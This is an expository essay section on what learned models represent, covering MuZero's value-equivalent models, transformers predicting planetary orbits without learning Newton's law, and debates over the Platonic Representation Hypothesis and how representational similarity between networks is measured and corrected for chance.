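Whether false model A is false depends on what its states represent. The model is wrong about the lift if the state it predicts stands for floor 3, but right if that state stands only for "somewhere worth 6 points on average", as long as the robot is delivering towels. The robot's planning uses only the value, so a theory that bases content on use would favour the second reading. Under either reading, the lift determines whether the prediction is correct.

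### What MuZero's model gets wrong

DeepMind's program MuZero learned to play chess, go, shogi and Atari video games at a very high level. It turns the current position into a list of numbers, predicts how each possible action would change the list, and searches through sequences of actions to find a good one. DeepMind trained it to predict rewards, values and its own choice of moves. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the part that predicts the next list has no training target of its own. Nothing in training requires the predicted list to match the board or the screen.

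*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) analyses MuZero as an example of a related principle, that a model needs to be right only about the long-run value of each policy. The 2026 survey describes the resulting model as correct about value even where it is wrong about what the agent would observe. That describes the aim fairly, but a trained MuZero doesn't fully achieve it.

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained 80 MuZero agents on three simple games. In Cart Pole, the player balances a pole on a moving cart. In Lunar Lander, the player lands a spacecraft, and in Breakout the player knocks out bricks with a ball. For each agent, the researchers took a state *s*, followed a sequence of *h* actions in the real game and in the agent's model, and compared the total rewards:

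$$\text{error} = \left|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_k - \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k u_k\right|$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward the game gives at step *k*, and $u_k$ is the reward the model predicts.

The error was close to zero over a few steps of the agent's usual behaviour but grew with longer sequences, so the models weren't fully value equivalent even for the behaviour that had produced their training data. The error was also larger for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, a model from early in training poorly predicted how well the same agent's later, better policy would do. This is a serious limitation because planning is meant to find better policies than the agent already has.

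The researchers then let the agents plan without their policy prior, the learned preferences that determine which actions the search tries first. In Cart Pole, planning still worked to some extent, though much less well than with a perfect model of the game. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, it failed completely. The prior normally speeds up the search, but it also keeps the search among familiar actions, where the model is most reliable. He and colleagues suggest that MuZero may succeed less because it plans with the model than because learning the model improves its value estimates and choice of moves. Their experiments didn't include chess or Go, where this might be different.

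MuZero supports the moderate transjective claim because its reward determines which differences its model needs to preserve, and because the model is more accurate for the moves the agent usually makes. But the errors that He and colleagues measured are errors about the game. When the model overestimates the reward for an unfamiliar series of moves, the estimate is still wrong, even though the agent's habits explain the mistake.

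### Predicting orbits without forces

Johannes Kepler discovered in the seventeenth century that planets move in ellipses, which made it possible to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Newton's law applies to falling apples and tides as well, whereas Kepler's ellipses describe only orbits.

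Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network that could predict orbits had learned anything like Newton's law. They simulated ten million sequences of positions, each from a solar system with up to ten planets, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict what came next. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions.

They then applied the test they had used for Othello. In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities determine what happens next. The researchers made up a hundred quantities that depended only on these, and retrained the network on a hundred examples of each. On new orbits, it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for nearly identical ones.

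Next they retrained the network to predict the force itself. Given one per cent of the true forces in our own solar system, it predicted the rest badly. They also retrained it on about ten thousand other solar systems and used symbolic regression, a method that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, to summarize its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different laws:

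| Sample | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| 1 | $\left(\sin\left(\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}\right)+1.45\right)\times\frac{1}{\frac{1}{r}+m_2}$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos\left(\sin\left(\frac{0.48}{m_1}\right)\right)$ |
| 4 | $\sin\left(r+8569.2+\frac{1}{m_1}\right)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

The formulas for samples 2, 3 and 5 don't include distance, so they imply that doubling a planet's distance from its sun would not change the force. Under Newton's law, the force would fall to a quarter. When the researchers gave a simple learner the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law for all five samples.

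All five formulas summarize the predictions of a single retrained network. If those predictions follow no simple law, a search for a formula will find a different bad fit in each sample. The table is good evidence that the network didn't apply Newton's law, but not that it applied any of the laws listed.

The task also has a hidden difficulty, because no network could work out a planet's mass from its path, and it needs the mass to calculate the force. Dividing the force on a planet by the planet's mass $m_1$ gives its acceleration, $G m_2 / r^2$, where $m_2$ is now the mass of the sun. This doesn't depend on $m_1$, so a heavy planet and a light one can follow exactly the same path. Vafa and colleagues dealt with this by including two true forces from each test orbit in the retraining data, which is enough to determine the missing constant. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with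 similar masses, where both bodies visibly move, but the formula they recovered, $m_1/e^r$, was still wrong.

Three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) did poorly on most of a smaller version of the test. They were given the planet's positions and ten numbers to extend, but were not told that the numbers were forces. Much stronger models have appeared since.

### Kepler or Newton

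In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the first study had encoded positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own symbol, so at the start of training neighbouring bins were as unrelated as any other two. Liu and colleagues found that a linear probe of the trained network could recover a bin's position only roughly, with an R² of 0.86 (the share of the variation that the prediction accounts for, where 1 is perfect). A network that represents positions imprecisely will have trouble calculating distances, and the force depends on distance.

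They therefore trained new networks on plain coordinates, with some random noise added to make the predictions more stable. They also varied how many past positions a network could use. Newton's laws need only the last two. If the planet is at $\vec r_t$ now and was at $\vec r_{t-1}$ one time step Δ*t* ago, its next position is approximately

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} - \frac{GM}{|\vec r_t|^3}\,\vec r_t\,\Delta t^2$$

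where *M* is the mass of the sun. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last term is the pull of the sun. For a planet on a circular orbit with *GM* = 1 and Δ*t* = 0.2, now at (1, 0) and previously at (0.9801, −0.1987), the formula gives (0.9799, 0.1987). The true position is (0.9801, 0.1987).

A network with a hundred past positions has another option, which is to fit an ellipse to them and continue along the curve. Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for both the force and the measurements of the ellipse:

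| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network with a short memory learned something like Newton's method, and the one with a long memory learned something like Kepler's. Both learned from the same kind of data about the same planets, so the difference was due to the learner. Both representations were correct, because the planets do move in ellipses and the sun does pull on them. The network with the long memory made better predictions, since an ellipse fitted to many noisy positions is more reliable than a force calculated from two.

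Liu and colleagues regard the Newtonian network as the one with real physical understanding, and speculate that it would cope better with unfamiliar situations. This is plausible, because if a collision knocked a planet onto a new orbit, most of the hundred past positions would still describe the old ellipse, while the last two would soon be enough to predict the next position again.

Their experiment was also easier than the original study they were trying to explain. Every sun had the same mass, so two positions were enough to calculate the pull. In the original study the suns' masses varied, so a network would have needed at least three positions to work out how strongly a particular sun pulled. The new results show that memory and encoding affect what a network learns about orbits, but they don't show that two positions would have been enough in the original study.

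The values of about 0.9 in the table are a reason to interpret probes cautiously. The network that seems to rely on ellipses has an R² of about 0.9 for force, which on its own might look like the discovery of Newton's law inside a network. It may be only a by-product, since force and the shape of an orbit are closely related. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that researchers also choose what to probe for. They looked for forces and ellipses because Newton and Kepler had already described them, and they could have missed a network that used some third method.

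Even an R² of 0.999 doesn't prove that the network uses the force to predict the next position. To test this, researchers could follow the approach of the Othello studies. They could change the force in the network's activations, leave the positions alone, and see whether the predicted path bends by the amount Newton's law requires.

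## Comparisons across many networks

The two networks that seemed to predict orbits in different ways were both small and had a single task. Some researchers think that such differences shrink as networks get larger and learn from more varied data. If so, different learners come to represent things in similar ways, which is one sense of "objective". This similarity might also suggest that the world determines how a good learner represents it.

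The best-known version of this idea is *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that neural networks with different designs, data and training objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows that objects cast on a wall. Photographs and sentences correspond to the shadows, and the hypothesis is that networks trained on either will come to represent the reality that produced them.

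"A statistical model of reality" could mean many things, and Huh and colleagues work out one candidate. Suppose a learner has to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. Under mild conditions, the best it can do is to make the similarity of *a* and *b* equal, up to a constant, to

$$K(a,b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

where *P*(*a*, *b*) is how often the two occur together. If waves and gulls each turn up in one moment in ten, and both turn up in one moment in twenty, the ratio is 0.05/0.01 = 5 and the similarity is about 1.6. Now imagine a world where every event has exactly one photograph and exactly one sentence. Counting photographs and counting sentences would give the same frequencies, so a learner that saw only photographs and one that saw only sentences would end up with the same table of similarities.

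### Comparing networks that use different numbers

Researchers compare two networks by checking which inputs produce similar activations within each one. They can't compare the activations number by number, because one network may produce 768 numbers and the other 4,096. Even when the counts match, the fifth number in one has no special connection with the fifth in the other.

A kernel is a table of these similarities. Its entry for inputs *i* and *j* is

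$$K_{ij} = f(x_i)\cdot f(x_j)$$

where *f*(*x*) is the activation for input *x*, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Suppose one network gives (2, 1) for a beach, (2, 0) for a lake and (0, 1) for an office. Another gives (1, 0, 2), (0, 0, 2) and (1, 0, 0). In both networks the beach and the lake have a similarity of 4, the beach and the office 1, and the lake and the office 0. The kernels are identical although the lists differ even in length.

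Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, measures how well two such tables match. After centering both tables, which removes their row and column averages, one calculates

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}}$$

where *K* and *L* are the centered tables. The result is 1 if the tables are the same up to scale. CKA is a global measure because every pair of inputs counts, including pairs that have nothing to do with each other. Huh and colleagues doubt that the exact similarity of an orange and Bill Gates matters much.

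They mostly used a local measure, mutual nearest neighbours. For each input *i*, let $A_i$ be the *k* inputs that the first network treats as most similar to it, and $B_i$ the *k* that the second does. The score is the average share that the two lists have in common:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|A_i \cap B_i|}{k}$$

This also works for an image network and a language network, given a set of captioned pictures. Each picture and its caption count as one item. If the ten pictures nearest to a picture of a beach and the ten captions nearest to its caption have three items in common, that item scores 0.3.

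### Strong networks resemble each other

Huh and colleagues grouped 78 vision networks by how many of 19 image-classification tasks they did well, then compared the representations of the networks within each group. Representations were more similar in groups of more competent networks. However, the networks also differed in training data, with some trained on artificial images, and this comparison doesn't separate the effect of data from that of competence. Competence was also measured by success at tasks that people chose.

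*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* also compared vision networks with language models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, measuring how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours the two networks shared. Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with the vision networks. Vision networks trained on captioned pictures matched the language models best, but they matched less well after further training to classify images.

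Earlier experiments, which the paper also cites, joined the first layers of one network to the last layers of another through a simple adjustable layer. In 2015 Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi found that this worked for a network trained on photographs of objects and one trained on photographs of places. This is better evidence than a similarity score about whether one network can use another's representations, because the later layers have to work with what they receive.

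Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. The first is the number of tasks, because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, as with the hotel robot's models of the lift. The second is network size. If there is a best representation, a large network is more likely than a small one to be able to learn it. The third is a bias towards simple solutions, which keeps large networks from settling on any of the many complicated ways to fit the same data.

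The argument from tasks explains agreement without showing that the world alone selects what to represent. If networks converge because their tasks overlap, networks with different tasks needn't converge, and Huh and colleagues accept this for systems with one special purpose. They also accept that:

- A caption can't convey everything about a solar eclipse, and a photograph can't express "I believe in the freedom of speech". Their proof requires each kind of data to contain all the information about the underlying events.
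- Robotics, among other fields, hasn't shown the same convergence.
- Researchers often want systems that think like people, and they favour designs that suit existing computer chips, so networks could become alike for reasons that have nothing to do with reality.
- The highest match between a language model and a vision network was only 0.16, out of a possible 1. They leave open whether the rest is noise or a real difference.

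### How much similarity is due to chance

A score of 0.16 is hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated networks would score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that for some measures, the score of unrelated networks depends on their size, which is a serious problem for a claim about what happens as networks grow.

The width of a layer is how many numbers it produces. Suppose two networks assign every input a long list of random numbers, independently of each other. In both networks, each input has a large similarity with itself and a small one with everything else, so the two kernels look alike even though neither network has learned anything. If both have width *d* and there are *n* inputs, CKA comes out at roughly

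$$\frac{d}{d+n}$$

With 1,024 inputs, unrelated networks have a CKA score of 0.5 at width 1,024 and 0.8 at width 4,096. CKA therefore makes wider networks seem more alike even if they have nothing in common.

Nearest neighbours are much less affected. With ten neighbours and 1,024 items, each item has 1,023 others to choose from. If the second network's choices have nothing to do with the first's, each of its ten neighbours has a chance of 10/1,023 of being on the first network's list. The expected score is therefore

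$$\frac{k}{n-1} = \frac{10}{1{,}023} \approx 0.01$$

whatever the width. A score of 0.16 means that 1.6 neighbours out of ten match on average, when chance would give 0.1.

Depth causes a different problem because nobody knows in advance which layers of two networks correspond. Researchers usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs to compare, while two with 48 layers each have 2,304. The best of 2,304 chance results will usually beat the best of 144, so deeper networks tend to get higher scores even if no layer of one is related to any layer of the other.

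The correction of Gröger and colleagues handles width and depth together:

1. Calculate the similarity for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each picture has a random partner, using the same shuffle for every layer.
3. Calculate all the similarities again and keep the highest, just as before.
4. Repeat the shuffling a few hundred times and find the threshold τ that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled results exceed.
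5. Rescale the original score *s* so that the threshold becomes zero and a perfect match remains 1:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\, 0\right)$$

Suppose a pair of wide networks has a CKA of 0.50 and shuffled captions give a threshold of 0.45. The corrected score is 0.05/0.55, or about 0.09. A neighbour score of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 falls only to 0.14.

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison of images and captions with 204 pairs of networks. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to the vision networks, before and after the correction. (For Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible, they used a smaller set of pairs.)

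| Measure | What it compares | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | all pairs of items | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a standard bias correction | all pairs of items | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes distance | overall shape | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, *k* = 10 | who is near whom | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, *k* = 100 | who is near whom | 0.79 | 0.79 |

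They conclude that global convergence largely disappears. The second row supports this conclusion, but it is slightly too strong for ordinary CKA, where a correlation of 0.45 is still considerable. All 204 pairs also remained more similar than chance on global measures. The correction removed most of the evidence that global similarity grows as language models improve.

Gröger and colleagues also tested whether the distances between neighbours match across networks. They used a version of CKA that counts only very close items, so that exact distances matter. The scores were near 1 before correction but about zero after it. So an image network and a language model may both place a beach next to a lake, but at different distances. On this basis they propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. This is a weaker claim than the Platonic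 one, since networks whose representations matched completely would also share neighbours.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise reports that the link between performance and similarity appears only with the nearest-neighbour measure, and that researchers do not agree on what the representations are supposed to converge to.

### Is the agreement local?

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once. Nearest-neighbour measures are local and ignore exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities, so either difference could explain the results.

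They therefore built a global measure that uses only the order of the distances between items. It links pairs of items from closest to farthest, skipping any pair that existing links already connect, until 1,023 links connect all 1,024 items with the smallest possible total distance. The score is the share of links that two networks have in common. After the same correction for chance, this score also rose with the size of the networks, and its rank correlation with the nearest-neighbour score across the 204 pairs was 0.968.

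To bring distances back in, You and colleagues gave each shared link a weight,

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_X - \log D_Y|}{\tau}\right)$$

where $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are the rescaled lengths of the link in the two networks. The smaller the number τ (which has nothing to do with the threshold above), the more closely the lengths have to agree. The last two columns of the table give how much of the original score was left.

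| τ | Weight of a link whose two lengths differ by 10% | Nearest neighbours | Links connecting all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some fall in the score was inevitable, as You and colleagues acknowledge, because a stricter requirement can only lower it. They also found that the advantage of larger networks faded as the requirement became stricter, which is more telling. They conclude that networks converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

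This conclusion agrees with Gröger and colleagues about distances but contradicts them about global structure. The evidence for the claim about global structure is weaker than the correlation of 0.968 suggests, because the linking procedure always connects each item to its nearest neighbour as long as no two distances are equal. With 1,024 items, those connections make up at least 512 of the 1,023 links, so at least half of the "global" structure consists of links between nearest neighbours.

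*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) doubts that even the nearest neighbours in these comparisons are really close. With only 1,024 items to choose from, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car, so an image network and a language model will both pick it. With millions of items, the image network might pick a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model picks a caption about the same model of car. The two networks then disagree, though both choices are reasonable.

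When Koepke and colleagues increased the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, the ten-neighbour score for one image network and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. This is still far above chance, but fewer than one neighbour in a hundred matched. The larger collection alone can't explain the fall, because pairs of image networks and pairs of language models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 on collections of a million or more. The score for image and text stayed about the same when it was based on the nearest 1 per cent of the collection, which is about ten neighbours out of 1,024. This suggests that what Gröger and colleagues call local agreement is agreement about broad categories, such as cars and beaches.

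Among newer language models, similarity to the vision network levels off as scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge rise. The trend partly continues when the models are compared on older tests that are closer to predicting text. For sound recordings, better language models didn't match the audio network any better.

Huh and colleagues found that longer captions improve the match between image and language networks, which suggests that missing information limits it. Koepke and colleagues found that the improvement stops at 100 to 250 words. Even with long descriptions, when image and language networks ranked all pairs of pictures by distance, their rankings agreed only 51 to 58 per cent as well as those of two vision networks. By CKA, which gives most weight to a few broad differences, the figure was 83 to 92 per cent.

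They describe the result with Jakob von Uexküll's word *Umwelt*, the world as a particular kind of animal perceives it. A tick perceives differences in temperature, and a bat perceives echoes. The comparison is partly apt because networks with different inputs organize detail differently. But the photograph from the same angle and the caption about the same model can both be right about the car. The disagreement is about which resemblance should count most, so it supports the moderate transjective claim but not the strong one.

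### Brain recordings

Brains differ from artificial networks in physical structure and in how they learn, so a match between a brain and a network would be more impressive than a match between two transformers. Huh and colleagues cite several studies that found such a match, and suggest that brains and networks face the same problem of extracting structure from images and sounds.

*The Platonic Brain* (Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues, 2026) tested the hypothesis with electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Six people watched the same three hours of the television series *The Big Bang Theory*. The researchers fed the recordings to 14 networks trained on EEG, the video to vision networks, and its captions to language models. They rated each EEG network by how well its activations predicted standard features of the recordings, such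 as the signal's strength at different frequencies.

Better EEG networks were more similar to EEG networks of other designs, by both nearest neighbours and CKA. They were also more similar to language models by CKA, but not consistently by nearest neighbours. Gröger and colleagues found the reverse for images and text. Waehner and colleagues suggest that EEG neighbourhoods may reflect low-level sights and sounds, while CKA picks up a weaker similarity in meaning spread over the whole recording, but they didn't test this.

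Waehner and colleagues had to change the correction for chance because each moment of a recording resembles the next. Any two recordings this smooth will share some neighbours, even if they are unrelated. Shuffling the moments destroys the smoothness and so underestimates the chance level. Instead, they shifted one recording in time relative to the other, moving the part that ran past the end to the beginning. In one comparison, similarity to a vision network rose with the size of the EEG network, but so did the similarity of the shifted recordings, so similarity above chance did not consistently increase.

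The study used six viewers and one television series, and its result for neighbours was only modestly above chance, so it can't settle whether agreement is local or global. It also compares networks trained on brain recordings, which may leave out much of what the brain represents.

### One world, shared data or shared design

Networks seem to agree at least on broad categories. This may be because they all track the same world, because they learned from data that people made in similar ways, or because engineers built and trained them alike. A similarity score can't distinguish these explanations. According to Landau and Keren, it also can't show what the networks' states are about.

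Stakenborg's explanation is shared data, since networks learn from photographs and text that people made at a human scale. People point cameras at faces, food and dogs, usually from about head height, and write about the same things. Koepke and colleagues also say that we would expect the agreement about categories, given overlapping internet data. This explanation is especially plausible for the Wikipedia test, because people chose the pictures and wrote captions to go with them.

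A study of colour by Huh and colleagues shows how hard it is to exclude people's influence. They measured how often pixels of two colours occur near each other in small photographs, and how similar colour words are in language models. Both gave roughly the arrangement of colours that people perceive. Human vision influenced both sources, so they are not independent routes to the same structure. Cameras record red, green and blue because human eyes have three types of cone, and the words come from people with those eyes. A camera built for an animal with four types of cone might well have given a different arrangement.

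Shared data doesn't rule out the influence of the world, however. People's interests explain why the internet contains many photographs of dogs and few close-ups of gravel, and that affects which distinctions a network learns. But the way a dog looks in a photograph also depends partly on features of the dog itself, such as its four legs, which people's interests don't explain.

Shared design could explain the result of the main comparison of images and text, since all the networks in it were transformers. Their training objectives differed more. Some predicted text, some classified pictures and some filled in missing parts of pictures. Colin Conwell and colleagues held some of these factors fixed while varying others in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation in brains and machines* (2024). They found that networks with very different designs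 and objectives predicted human brain activity about equally well, and that differences in training images had the largest and most consistent effect.

In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025), Joséphine Raugel and colleagues went further by training their own networks. They varied the size of one type of vision network, the length of its training and the kind of images it saw, including everyday photographs, satellite images and pictures of cells. Each factor affected how closely the network matched human brain activity, and the largest networks trained on everyday photographs matched best. This supports Stakenborg's explanation, although people also grow up seeing everyday scenes. The study measured similarity to brains, so we can't infer from it how similar a network trained on satellite images would be to one trained on photographs.

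Her explanation also predicts less agreement among networks that don't learn from pictures and text of this kind. Sathya Edamadaka and colleagues tested nearly sixty such networks in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025). The networks had learned about molecules, materials and proteins from different inputs, including strings of symbols, graphs of chemical bonds and the positions of atoms. They represented small molecules in very similar ways, and those that predict the forces between atoms became more alike as they improved. Shared photographs can't explain this similarity, so it is some of the best evidence that a common subject matter can produce agreement. However, chemists chose which molecules to include and which properties the networks should predict.

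The same study found another kind of agreement. When tested on structures very unlike those in their training data, nearly all the networks produced similar representations that contained little information. The representations were similar because they all left out real differences between the structures.
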